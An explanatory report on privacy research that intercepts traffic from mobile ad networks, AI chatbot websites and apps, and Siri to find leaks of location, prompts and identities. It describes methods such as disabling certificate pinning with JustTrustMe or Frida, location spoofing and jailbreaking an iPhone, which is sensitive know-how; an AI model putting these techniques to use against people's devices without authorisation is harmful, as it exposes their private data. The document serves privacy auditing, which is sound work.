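None of these works on every app. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, tested mental health apps on a Samsung Galaxy S24. They decrypted the traffic of 8 of the 20 apps they could fully use. The other 12 resisted interception, so the researchers could see only which servers those apps contacted. One of the 12, Wysa, stops running if it detects a common interception tool. The proportion that resisted is far higher than in the study by Pradeep and colleagues, but the sample is small and some of the apps resist interception by means other than pinning.

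iPhones are harder still. For *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026), researchers had to jailbreak a phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions on what its software can do. They chose an iPhone 8 because its start-up code has a flaw that Apple can't patch. The newest system it can run is a version of iOS 16, so the results may not hold for current iPhones.

### Eight phones and a choice of cities

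Hu and colleagues connected eight Moto G4 phones to a router that sent their traffic through mitmproxy, an intercepting proxy. A program called Monkey operated each app for five minutes with random taps and other input. For apps that required a login, the researchers recorded the steps once and replayed them. Where possible, they used Android 4.4.4, an old version that worked with JustTrustMe, a tool that disables certificate pinning. They ran apps that failed on that version on Android 7.1.2 and left pinning in place.

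Instead of moving the phones between cities, the researchers used location spoofing, which makes a device report a chosen place. Software on the phone intercepted each app's request for the GPS position and returned coordinates in, for example, Honolulu. Many ad networks compare the coordinates with the phone's IP address, so the researchers also sent the traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's IP address with that of one of its servers. They picked a server to match the coordinates.

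They built two datasets this way. For the first, they ran 1,100 popular apps with the phones appearing to be in New York and in Lincoln, Nebraska. Removing apps that produced no traffic left 1,026 apps and 814,117 flows, where a flow is one recorded exchange between a phone and a server. For the second, they ran 110 of the apps, chosen at random, in ten cities, including New York and Lincoln, which produced 535,655 flows.

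### How the algorithm counts a leak

The researchers knew the personal details on their test phones, so they could search the traffic for them. Their list had 15 entries. It included identifiers such as the advertising ID, personal details such as an email address and date of birth, usernames and passwords, and three kinds of location data: GPS coordinates, IP address and postcode. For each app in each city, the matching algorithm works as follows:

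1. It extracts the web address of every request and splits the parameters into pairs of a name and a value, such as "lat" and "40.7580".
2. It compares each value with the list of personal details, both in plain form and as hashes. A hash is a code computed from a piece of data, and the same data always gives the same code. The researchers used four standard hash functions.
3. If a value matches, it records a leak for the app.
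4. It looks up the domain that received the value in a list of domains and their owners, then assigns the leak to that organisation. If the domain isn't on the list, the leak goes under "Others".

The lookup is useful because a large advertising company may receive an email address through one domain and coordinates through another. In a separate step, the researchers identified the domains that belong to ad networks by combining public lists with three web-security services, and reported an accuracy of 92 percent.

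Each matching pair counts separately, so one request with an advertising ID, an IP address and coordinates can add three leaks to the total. Hashed coordinates are also harder to find than most hashed identifiers. An email address has one usual spelling, so its hash is predictable, but if a library drops one digit from a latitude before hashing it, the hash changes completely and the search finds nothing.

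The search also misses data hidden in more elaborate ways. Continella and colleagues found that InMobi's ad library hashed a phone's Android ID, scrambled the hash with a random key and encrypted the result before sending it. ThreatMetrix, an analytics library, scrambled the phone's location along with other data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss data hidden with custom methods, so their recordings may contain more leaks than they reported.

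### How precise the coordinates were

Hu and colleagues examined the coordinates that 35 ad networks received, and 28 received coordinates with six or more decimal places. Fifteen networks received 13 to 15 decimals, though the researchers considered only eight of those decimals valid. Because the researchers had set the coordinates themselves, eight valid decimals suggest that a network received the spoofed position without meaningful rounding.

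Few networks seem to have needed this much detail for targeting. The researchers also surveyed the 30 leading mobile ad networks and found that only 4 let advertisers target precise addresses, while 7 let them target only by country. These 30 may not include all of the 28, but many of the 28 were probably receiving a more precise location than their advertisers could use.

Of the remaining seven networks, four received coordinates with three decimals and three received coordinates with only one, or steps of about 11 kilometres. InMobi was one of those three, but EFF found that by 2026 InMobi's documentation advised developers to request precise location. InMobi may have changed its practice, or the search may have missed coordinates that its library disguised.

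### Which cities had the most leaks

In the first dataset, New York had 67,844 location-related leaks and Lincoln had 51,217. Hu and colleagues took this to support their assumption that ad networks collect more location data in larger cities. But New York had the fewest leaks in the ten-city dataset, where the published totals cover all kinds of personal data. The table combines those totals with counts of location-based ads from *User Privacy Leakage in Location-based Mobile Ad Services*, a thesis by Lin (2019), one of the researchers.

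| City | Leaks of personal data | Ad network with the most leaks | Location-based ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 22,328 | AdMob | 20 |
| Albuquerque | 17,699 | LKQD | 3 |
| Honolulu | 16,996 | LKQD | 21 |
| Washington, D.C. | 16,005 | LKQD | 20 |
| Charleston | 14,576 | AdMob | 16 |
| Blacksburg | 14,069 | AdMob | 11 |
| Houston | 13,095 | AdMob | 19 |
| Los Angeles | 11,875 | LKQD | 36 |
| Lincoln | 10,808 | AdMob | 6 |
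| New York | 10,140 | AdMob | 38 |

The two datasets count different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. In the ten-city set, advertising IDs made up about half of all leaks and GPS coordinates only about 14 percent. Hu and colleagues write that location leaks in the ten cities followed a pattern similar to that in the first dataset, but they don't publish the figures for each city. In the published totals, larger cities clearly don't always have more leaks.

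The researchers also concluded that denser cities had more location-based ads. They counted an ad as location-based if the business directory Yelp listed the advertiser as local, or if the advertiser's home page contained the city's name. The second test may well favour New York, since companies mention it on their websites for many reasons. Albuquerque is an exception to the pattern. It has more than half a million residents but had only 3 location-based ads, while Blacksburg, a small university town, had 11.

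The first dataset also suggests that New York had more location-based advertisers simply because it had more advertisers overall. In New York, 173 of 782 advertisers were location-based, compared with 72 of 322 in Lincoln, or 22 percent in both cities.

### How one ad network can dominate the totals

LKQD, a video ad platform, averaged 3,399 leaks per app, and AOL came second with 360. An app that ran once in every city of both datasets ran for at most an hour in total, so LKQD averaged almost one leak per second. By the published counts, LKQD accounted for roughly a third of all the GPS leaks in the two datasets.

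LKQD also had the most leaks of any network in four cities but hardly any in the other six. The researchers suggest it may have lost the ad auctions in those six. If so, a city's total could depend heavily on whether LKQD won the auctions there. LKQD doesn't fully explain the totals, though, because AdMob, Google's mobile ad network, had the most leaks in Las Vegas, the city with the highest total.

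A high count doesn't necessarily mean greater harm, either. A company that receives the same coordinates 300 times in five minutes learns little more than one that receives them once. LKQD received only three kinds of data: advertising IDs, IP addresses and GPS coordinates. Amazon received 11 kinds in only 736 flows, and may have been able to build a fuller profile. The number of companies that received a precise position would be more useful for comparing cities than the number of times they received it.

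### Downtown Dallas and a lake

Hu and colleagues ran a smaller and better-controlled test that compared an urban area, downtown Dallas, with a rural one, Lake Ray Roberts, a reservoir well to the north. They picked five random points in each area and tested 10 popular apps, which contained 29 ad libraries in total. At every point, they ran each app 10 times for 10 minutes. Each downtown test ran at the same time as a lake test, with the same recorded input, so the time of day couldn't account for a difference.

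Most kinds of personal data leaked about equally often in the two areas, but four did not:

| Data | Average leaks downtown | Average leaks at the lake |
|---|---|---|
| GPS coordinates | 10 | 47 |
| IP address | 42 | 144 |
| Advertising ID | 35 | 131 |
| Android ID | 22 | 210 |

LKQD and another network, Tappx, collected most of the data at the lake and never appeared downtown. The researchers attribute this to stronger bidders winning the auctions in a busy city centre and leaving the rural ad slots to less competitive networks. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it recorded only the phones' traffic, not the bids.

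The test suggests that ad networks respond to GPS coordinates and not just IP addresses. VPN companies offer servers in cities, so the phones with reservoir coordinates probably had Dallas IP addresses like the others and differed from them only in their coordinates.

It's harder to generalise from this to other rural areas because the experiment covered only one city and one lake. Repeating the test 10 times at each point improves the estimate only for that point. Hu and colleagues also published averages without any measure of how much the runs varied.

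### What a change of city can isolate

If two runs of an app differ only in the phone's apparent location, location must explain any difference in the traffic. But two runs are rarely identical in every other respect, because timestamps, random identifiers and loading times change from one run to the next. Continella and colleagues ran each of 100 popular apps up to 20 times, then once more without changing any private data, and 82.1 percent of the apps still produced unexplained differences.

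Agrigento removes much of this variation by feeding apps the same timestamps and random numbers every time, but its results for location were still poor. When the researchers changed only the phone's location and tested the 100 most popular apps of July 2016, Agrigento correctly flagged one app and wrongly flagged 11.

Searching for known values, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids most of these false alarms. A single match with the spoofed coordinates shows that a network received them. But random variation still affects the number of matches, and the researchers report no repeated runs outside Dallas. In the ten-city dataset, Lincoln had under 7 percent more leaks than New York, and without repeats the data can't show whether a second run would have reversed the order.

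The researchers changed the coordinates and the IP address together, so repeating the experiment wouldn't show which one an ad network was reacting to. A tester could find out by changing one at a time, although a mismatch between the two might itself alter the network's behaviour.

The VPN can also distort the results. Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby (2026), in *Where You Are Changes What You Get*, visited the same websites from computers in five countries and through VPN servers in those countries. Of the 1,157 sites they could reach from all five, 61 percent behaved significantly differently over the VPN in at least one country. In India, the median number of requests per site rose from 120 to 375, possibly because the VPN bypassed local blocking. In Germany, many ad-related scripts disappeared.

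The United States was the least affected of the five, with a median of 214 requests locally and 217 over the VPN. This is somewhat reassuring about the results of Hu and colleagues, whose cities were all American, though apps may not react to VPNs in the same way as websites. For their main study, Chouaki and colleagues used only computers that were physically in each country. They visited every page three times and reported a behaviour only if it occurred on all three visits. A phone experiment could do the same, but it would need phones in every city.

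Another problem with experiments in several countries is that the app itself may differ between them. For *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps*, Kumar, Virkud and colleagues (2022) collected 5,684 popular Android apps in 26 countries. According to a summary in Schneier on Security's *Differences in App Security/Privacy Based on Country*, 118 of the apps contained a different number of ad trackers in some countries. Some apps are also available only in certain places. *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps* (2025) compared such apps and found regional differences in their libraries and permissions. Facebook's library, for instance, was more common in Los Angeles than in Tokyo. Testers should therefore install the same copy of the app everywhere if they want to isolate the effect of location, or download the local version if they want to know what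 local users experience.

### What the old phones left out

Hu and colleagues ran their study on Android 4.4.4, which was five years old when they published. That version granted apps every permission they requested at installation and didn't let users share only an approximate location, so every app that asked for a precise location got it. Under these conditions, 28 of 35 networks received precise coordinates. Users of current phones can prevent this by choosing approximate location.

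The researchers couldn't decrypt all the traffic from apps that needed Android 7.1.2 because pinning was still in place. Android 7 also made apps built for it ignore certificates added by the user unless the developer allows them, so a proxy can fail even without pinning. Lin notes that popular apps with pinning sometimes require a newer version of Android, so the gaps may be largest among the apps people use most.

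### Location from Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals

A phone with spoofed GPS coordinates can still detect the Wi-Fi networks around it. Public and commercial databases list the positions of many Wi-Fi routers, so a company that receives a router's identifier can often look up where the phone is. Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters in shops and stations, can reveal a phone's position inside a building. A company may therefore be able to tell that a phone with its GPS set to Las Vegas is actually in a laboratory in Nebraska. If a library sends only the names of nearby networks, searching its traffic for coordinates will miss the leak.

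*Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) investigated libraries that scan for such signals and found 52 of them in 9,976 Android apps. Many of these libraries also provide analytics, and nine offer advertising or user profiling. The researchers ran the apps on 16 Pixel 3a phones, half with Android 9 and half with Android 12. The phones used a modified version of the operating system that recorded data as apps passed it to the encryption software, so the researchers did not need a proxy or their own certificate.

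A library that activates only when it detects a beacon may do nothing in a laboratory without one, so the researchers injected signals. When an app requested a scan of the phone's surroundings, the modified system added invented Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth beacons to the results. A small computer nearby also broadcast recorded beacon signals every five seconds. The invented devices had palindromic addresses, such as 12:34:56:65:43:21. If one of these addresses appeared in an app's traffic, the researchers knew that the app had sent its scan results.

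In these tests, 86 percent of the apps sent at least one type of sensitive data, a category that includes device identifiers and email addresses as well as location. About 18 percent of the apps sent a precise location, and 20 percent an approximate one. Far fewer sent scan data, with just under 2 percent sending the name of the Wi-Fi network the phone was using and 0.32 percent sending details of other networks nearby. 563 apps sent location data without declaring it in Google's Data safety section.

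One library, Vizbee, which connects phones to televisions, obtained a clue to the phone's location without the location permission. It used a known flaw in Android 9 and earlier versions to read the name of the Wi-Fi network (its SSID), which it stored in a variable called "hackedSsid". In the traffic that the researchers recorded, the latitude and longitude fields contained only the word "UNKNOWN", but the network's name was included. An auditor who only checked the location permission and searched for coordinates would have missed it.

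Many libraries also made location data easier to link to a person over time. Girish and colleagues found that 39 percent of the libraries they observed collected GPS data along with identifiers for the user or device. Fourteen percent linked the advertising ID, which users can reset, to a more permanent identifier, so the company behind the library could recognise the phone after a reset and add new locations to its old record.

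These results come from phones in the European Union, where privacy law is relatively strict, so the same libraries may collect more elsewhere. Some of these libraries scan only inside a geofence, an area the company has marked on a map, such as the surroundings of a shop. Signal injection alone won't activate them if the phone reports a position outside the geofence. A tester would also have to spoof the GPS coordinates and repeat the test in enough places to enter some of the geofences.

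## Intercepted traffic from AI chatbots

In spring 2026, three research teams recorded what AI chatbots send to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbot websites, and a team at Stony Brook University tested 42. A third team, mostly from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, tested nine services on the web and eight of them as Android apps. All three found parts of users' conversations going to advertising or analytics companies, usually through the same tracking code that online shops and news sites use. None of the studies was mainly about location, but many of the test prompts asked for something nearby, and one Android app sent coordinates to another company.

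### How a page title gives away a conversation

Tracking code on an ordinary website sends a report, called a page view, each time a visitor opens a page. The report usually includes the page's address, its title (the text in the browser tab) and an identifier such as a cookie. The tracking company learns little about the visitor from a shop page's title such as "Men's Running Shoes".

Chatbot sites give each conversation its own page and address. The chatbot writes a short title for the conversation based on the user's prompt, and many sites use it as the page title. Tracking code that collects the page title therefore collects a summary of what the user asked. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) explain in *Penny for Your Prompts* that the code works as it does on other websites, but the titles reveal far more. If someone asks for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, the title may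 contain both the medical subject and the place.

The address of a conversation is usually a random code that reveals nothing by itself, but on some sites anyone who has the address can open the conversation. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that this was the default on Grok and, for people without an account, on Perplexity. On other sites only the logged-in owner can open the conversation, but a tracking company that receives the address can still tell when the user returns to it.

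### One question for 20 chatbots

Jazlan and colleagues created a new account on each of 20 popular chatbot websites and typed "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health matter with an implied request for location. They recorded the browser's traffic from when the page began to load until the chatbot finished answering. They then decompressed and decoded the traffic and searched it for the content of the conversation, such as the prompt or the conversation's title and address, and for the user's identity, such as a name or email address. They also searched for hashes of these details.

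Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and many of the recipients were not advertisers. All 17 used outside analytics services, and 12 used advertising services. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties, but this is partly because of ownership. Gemini sent its page title to Google Analytics, which the researchers classed as a platform party rather than a third party because Google owns both.

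Fifteen chatbots shared conversation addresses or identifiers with a total of 29 destinations. The researchers' table includes Gemini among the 15, but they write that Gemini contacted no third party, so only 14 chatbots may have sent an address or identifier to another company.

Some sites also revealed users' identities to other companies. On the Claude and Mistral websites, a customer-support tool from Intercom received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the tool. Perplexity sent a hashed email address to Singular, a marketing company, and SeaArt sent one to TikTok. Hashing offers little protection because a company that receives the same hash from two sites can tell that it belongs to the same user.

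The researchers did not search for coordinates or place names, so their results can't show whether a site passed on the user's position. But every company a browser contacts sees the user's IP address, which gives a rough location. Character.AI also included the user's IP address and email address in the data it sent to Statsig, a service for testing new features.

### How Genspark sent the prompt to Google

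Genspark, an AI search and workspace site, answered the question about pregnancy tests with nearby options and an embedded Google map, which the user's browser loaded directly from Google. Genspark had put the user's exact words into the search field of the map's URL, so Google received "pregnancy test near me" in the request for the map.

The browser can also attach Google's cookies to such a request. If the user is logged in to Google in the same browser, Google may be able to link the question to a named account. The prompt didn't name a place, so Google presumably had to interpret "near me" using the IP address or data it already had about the user.

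Genspark needed a source for its map of nearby pharmacies, so contacting Google was not necessarily over-collection. Sending the user's exact words was harder to justify, since a search for "pharmacy" would have produced much the same map. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark's server could interpret the question and send Google only coordinates or a cleaned-up search term. This would keep the pregnancy test out of the request, but Google could learn more about the user's location from coordinates than from the original prompt.

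The recording caught this transfer only because the map loaded in the browser and not on Genspark's server.

### Session replay

A session-replay service records what a page displays and what the visitor does there, so the site's owner can replay the visit like a video. Designers use these recordings to find confusing menus or broken buttons. On a chatbot site, the page displays the conversation, so the service may record that too.

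Jazlan and colleagues found Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service, on four of the 20 sites. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent it the exact prompt and readable parts of the answer. The recordings also included the user's name and email address because the sites displayed them on the page. Clarity could therefore receive a question about a pregnancy test along with the chatbot's reply and the user's name.

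The fourth site, Microsoft Copilot, sent its Clarity data to a Microsoft address. The researchers found message identifiers in that data but no readable conversation text. Site owners can set session-replay tools to mask text before it leaves the browser, so a site that uses such a tool isn't necessarily sending out conversations.

### Which user action triggers a leak

Bekos and colleagues suspected that a single prompt would miss some leaks, because tracking code responds to many actions. They tested 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 services for education, health or legal advice between 6 and 20 May 2026. They worked from the eastern United States and accepted all tracking when a site asked for consent.

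The researchers asked the general-purpose chatbots about the weather in a city and then, in a new conversation, for a dentist in a neighbourhood of that city. They then switched between the two conversations. They sent the specialised services prompts suited to each service's subject, such as a question about immigration status or a description of anxiety.

Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and four sent the exact prompt. The counts for specialised services were eight and five, bringing the reported totals to 21 for titles and nine for prompts. These totals count iAsk twice, once as an educational service and once for its companion mode. If it is counted once, 20 of the 42 platforms sent titles and eight sent exact prompts.

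The four general-purpose chatbots that sent exact prompts were You.com, Writesonic, ZenoChat and Kimi. Both test prompts named the city, so trackers on these sites received a place the user had typed, with no location permission involved. The researchers did not report how many of the leaked titles contained a place name. On Character.AI and PolyBuzz, where users talk to fictional characters, the title was just the character's name.

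To find out what had triggered the leaks, the researchers used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs what each script on a page reads and sends. An ordinary traffic recording shows, for example, that a title went to Google. The VisibleV8 log also shows which script read the title and from which part of the page.

They then repeated the test with one action per session. The prompt was a request for pharmacies near the user and named a city and state. If a title or prompt left the browser only after a particular action, that action was the likely trigger. They tested nine of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that had leaked, leaving out ChatGPT and Grok, which had removed the trackers by then, and the two character sites.

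| User action | Chatbots that leaked | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a prompt | 6 of 9 | Some trackers read the prompt itself; others found the title already in place |
| Opening an earlier conversation | 9 of 9 | The site reported a new page view, including the title |
| Deleting a conversation | 1 of 9 | Writesonic sent the title to Google Analytics |
| Scrolling through an answer | 4 of 7 | The same trackers ran again, with no new recipients |
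| Clicking an unrelated button | 4 of 7 | The same trackers ran again, with no new recipients |

Opening an earlier conversation had such a large effect because its title already existed. In a new conversation, the chatbot often takes a moment to write the title, and the tracking code may report the page view before then. QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn leaked only when the user reopened a conversation, so a test that ended after the first answer would have missed these leaks.

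According to the logs, trackers also collected the text in several ways. Google Analytics read the page title directly, while Meta's tracking code looked up the part of the page that contains it. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Clarity copied the prompt from the text box before the chatbot had produced a title. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that collected the address also received the prompt. On Manus, the analytics service Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, including conversation titles in the sidebar.

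These leaks were often linked to a person. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, in readable or hashed form. On eight of them, the same company received both the email address and part of the conversation. For six of these, the researchers found a direct link between the two, such as a shared cookie or a single request that contained both.

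The action tests make the explanation for these leaks convincing, but the frequency of the leaks is less certain because the researchers ran only one session for each combination of site and account type. For example, Kimi, ZenoChat, ChatGPT and Manus leaked many times more often when the user had registered with a Gmail address, but the researchers say they would need a separate study to confirm this difference.

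### Nine services and eight Android apps

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. They found that 44 outside organisations received data and that every chatbot used at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots.

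*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests that a research team ran in Spain in May 2026. The team tested the websites in Chrome and the apps on a modified Pixel 3a phone, and it also examined the apps' code. In its prompts, the team posed as a user with a medical condition. The researchers varied the cookie choice, the type of account and whether the user shared the conversation. They analysed each combination once because early trials had given the same result every time.

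Grok disclosed the most on the web. When a user shared a conversation, the public page sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to companies including Meta and TikTok, Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*. Grok also sent conversation addresses and titles to its own tracking server, which Cornelißen says forwarded them to Meta and TikTok. A browser ad blocker can't stop this forwarding and a recording of browser traffic can't capture it, so a tester can at best infer it, for example from settings that the site loads in the browser.

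The researchers found no evidence that any tracking company had read a conversation. They put test links in Grok conversations, and Cornelißen reports that these received 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. The visits don't show who or what found the links, or whether a tracker had passed on the address of the conversation.

IMDEA Networks had published early results for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in May. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objected that the report was more dramatic than its evidence justified, because a leaked address would let a tracker open the conversation only on Grok and under some Perplexity settings, not on ChatGPT or Claude. The objection is fair about addresses, but it doesn't apply to titles and prompts, which a recipient can read without opening the conversation.

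### What the Android apps sent

The clearest location finding in any of the three studies concerns Claude's Android app. According to Cornelißen, it sent location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a company that detects fraud. The other published findings about the apps mostly involve identifiers and text:

| Android app | Data sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location coordinates and device identifier | Sift Science, a fraud-detection company |
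| Perplexity | Text the user typed | Wingify, which tests different versions of apps and websites |
| Copilot | Advertising identifier | Adjust, which measures the results of advertising |
| Meta AI | Device identifier | Meta's own servers |

Location can help a company spot a stolen account, for instance when someone logs in from Madrid and an hour later from Singapore. Fraud detection is therefore a more defensible reason than advertising to collect coordinates. But a user who asks about a medical condition doesn't need to share a location to get an answer, so by the strict definition the transfer is over-collection. A rough location would also normally be enough to detect logins from different countries.

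Cornelißen does not report how exact the coordinates were, which location permission the app had, or what triggered the transfer. The coordinates might have come from the phone's location services or been estimated from the phone's IP address. A tester could find out which by setting the location services to one place and using an IP address from another. Repeating the test with only approximate location allowed would show whether the app stays within that limit.

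If Sift's code runs inside Claude's app, it has the same access to location as the app, just as an ad library would. Sift is not an ad network, so an audit that searched only for advertising companies would miss it.

### Private chats and refused cookies

Seven of the 20 chatbots in the study by Jazlan and colleagues had a private or temporary mode, which typically keeps a conversation out of the user's history and out of model training. When the researchers repeated their prompt in this mode, they found no third party receiving the user's identity or any content from the conversation.

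ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Qwen still contacted third parties in private mode, with 13 different combinations of chatbot and outside domain. Normal mode had 178, but that figure covers all 20 chatbots, so the two can't be compared directly. The private-mode count also leaves out anything the site sent while first loading, because recording began only when the private session started.

One of the three companies contacted in private mode was Mapbox, which supplies online maps. Online maps usually load as small squares, and the request for each square identifies the area it covers. Mapbox may therefore have learned roughly where the user was, or at least which area the chatbot showed. The researchers would not have caught this because they did not search for coordinates.

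Providers describe private mode mainly in terms of storage, training and personalisation. They don't promise it will limit tracking, so they could add trackers to private chats without breaking their word.

Refusing cookies protects users less reliably. Rijo reports that 80.8 percent of the third-party services in the IMDEA study remained active after users rejected non-essential cookies. Cornelißen reports that trackers on four of the nine chatbots continued to collect data, and that five websites sent conversation addresses to trackers, three of them without the user's consent. Aniketh Girish, one of the researchers, says in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that refusing cookies "helps in some cases" but is not always enough.

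If a user accepted all cookies on Claude's website, Claude forwarded data about the user's activity to 11 advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. According to Cornelißen, refusing them prevented this forwarding and turned off Meta's tracking code and Datadog, a monitoring service. Paying for an account had no clear effect on any of the nine services.

Sharing a conversation can undo much of this protection. On all nine services, anyone with the link could open a shared conversation without logging in. Nine outside companies had code on these pages and could see the whole conversation.

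### What providers changed

Bekos and colleagues confirmed that, during their research, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had collected conversation titles. The researchers notified the other platforms where they had found leaks. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings, while Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to their teams. Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged the message.

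The IMDEA team contacted xAI, the maker of Grok, on 17 April and had received no reply by the time of its September manuscript, Cornelißen reports. Grok's conversation links were still public on 10 September. Perplexity stopped sending conversation addresses to Meta on 3 April, possibly because of a lawsuit. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy in August, but the researchers don't say whether their work prompted it.

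With so many changes in a few months, even an accurate finding can soon be out of date. Anyone repeating these tests should record the date and, for apps, the exact version.

### Why the counts differ

The headline figures of 17 out of 20, 21 out of 42 and six out of nine measure different things. Jazlan and colleagues counted any chatbot that shared information with a third party. Bekos and colleagues counted only those that sent a title or prompt to a tracker. Oliveira and colleagues also counted conversation addresses and screenshots. They treated Google, Microsoft and Meta's advertising and analytics services as third parties, even on those companies' own chatbots.

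All nine services in the IMDEA study were also in the other two, which allows a closer comparison. The three teams disagree considerably about which of the nine websites, leaving the Android apps aside, sent out titles or words from the prompt:

| Website | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | No | Yes, to Meta | No |
| **Claude** | Yes, to Intercom | No | No |
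| **DeepSeek** | No | Yes, to ByteDance | No |
| **Gemini** | Only to Google Analytics | No; same-owner domains excluded | Yes |
| **Grok** | No | Yes, to Google | Yes |
| **Le Chat** | No | No | Yes |
| **Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity** | No | No | No |

The results for Gemini differ at least partly because the teams treated Google's own domains differently. For ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, Jazlan and colleagues may have ended their tests too early, since they did not return to earlier conversations. The country could matter too, because sites often load fewer trackers in Europe, where privacy law is stricter. That can't explain the results for Le Chat, which sent out titles in Spain but not in the American test.

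The two studies' results also differ on session replay. Bekos and colleagues tested Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn too, but none of the three is on their list of chatbots that leaked exact prompts. The sites may have changed their settings between the studies. The difference could also come from the search method. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the traffic before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching for the prompt in its original form and in the encoding used for web addresses, which would miss text inside a compressed recording.

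A positive result in any of these studies is strong evidence, because the researchers found their own words in data going to another company. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since it means only that one team, using one set of actions and one search method, did not find the text on that day.

### Why a website can't stand in for an app

Two of the three studies left out mobile apps, and the IMDEA results show that this can miss some trackers. Rijo reports that of the 34 advertising and tracking organisations the team identified, only 11 appeared both on websites and in Android apps, while 15 appeared only on websites and 8 only in apps.

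Many apps display some of their screens in a WebView, a browser window built into the app, where web trackers can run much as they do in an ordinary browser. WebViews accounted for about 71 percent of the server addresses that the Android apps contacted, and for 98 percent of Grok's and 91 percent of Perplexity's. But these figures count distinct addresses, not the amount or sensitivity of the data, and a single connection made outside a WebView could still contain precise coordinates.

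The app can also read data that a website normally can't, such as the phone's advertising identifier. A website must ask for location through the browser, while an app may already have permission to read it in the background.

Some AI apps also contain conventional ad libraries. Georgiou and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 mental health apps whose traffic they captured contacted advertising services or attribution services, which identify the ad that led a person to install an app. The advertising companies in their results included BidMachine and InMobi, two of the four whose libraries EFF singled out for collecting location by default. The main recipients in the website studies were instead Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance.

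Fewer Android apps than websites disclosed parts of conversations, but the disclosed coordinates came from an app. A chatbot's website and its app can leak different data to different companies, so an audit of location tracking has to test the app itself, with location permission both granted and refused.

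## Intercepted traffic from assistants built into the operating system

System assistants are harder to test than chatbot apps because their traffic mixes with everything else the operating system sends to its maker. In *AppleStorm*, the most detailed published interception, Magid (2025) found that Siri on a Mac sent Apple his precise location, the names of apps on his computer and the text of his WhatsApp messages. Apple has since rebuilt Siri and changed where it processes many requests. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the new version.

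### A weather question on a Mac

Magid turned on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, on a Mac. He routed the Mac's traffic through mitmproxy, the same intercepting proxy that Hu and colleagues used for ad networks. His first prompts were "Hello", "What can you do?" and "What is the time right now?" None of them produced traffic, so Siri had probably answered them on the Mac.

He then asked, "What is the weather today?" Siri sent one packet to an Apple dictation server and another to an Apple search server. Certificate pinning kept him from reading the first. He could decrypt the second, but its format leaves out the names of the data fields, so he had to work out what each value meant. Two of the numbers were the coordinates of the café where he was working.

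The packet also listed Apple's own weather app and one belonging to a copy of Windows running in a virtual machine on the Mac. When Magid asked about email instead, Siri sent a list of the email apps he had installed. He also found the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion, apparently because Siri reports details of any audio that is playing.

To read the pinned traffic, Magid used Frida, a tool that can change a program while it runs, to switch off the certificate check in Siri's background process. The decrypted packets included a list of the apps he had open.

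Magid writes that once a user allows Siri to use location, Siri attaches it to every request, whether or not the request needs it. Magid's slides for the Black Hat security conference support a narrower claim:

| Request | Where Siri handled it | Data sent to Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, weather, web search or article search | Cloud | Location, apps related to the question, open apps, audio details |
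| Sending a message | On the Mac | Message data, open apps, audio details |
| Email or calendar | On the Mac | Open apps, audio details |

The first row includes a clear case of over-collection, because a calculation doesn't need a location. But the slides list no location for messages, email or calendar requests, and the three opening prompts produced no traffic.

The coordinates are good evidence that Siri could send a precise location, though Magid reports a match at only one place. An iPhone might also behave differently, because Macs have no GPS receiver and usually estimate their position from nearby Wi-Fi networks.

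### Messages that Apple's servers did not need

Magid next asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message. Siri sent the text and the recipient's phone number to Apple's dictation server, and still did so after he turned off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but that encryption doesn't protect the copy Siri sends to Apple.

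He then blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers, and the WhatsApp message still went through. This shows directly that Siri could send the message without sending Apple a copy, though the copy could still have some other benefit, such as more accurate speech recognition. The same method would work less well for location. Magid warns that blocking Apple's search server impairs Siri, and a failed search wouldn't show which part of the blocked data Siri had needed.

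Lumia Security, Magid's employer, reported the findings to Apple in February 2025. In March, Apple acknowledged the issue and said it would work on a fix. In July, Apple told Magid that the issue resulted from how other companies' apps used SiriKit, its toolkit for connecting apps to Siri, and was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence.

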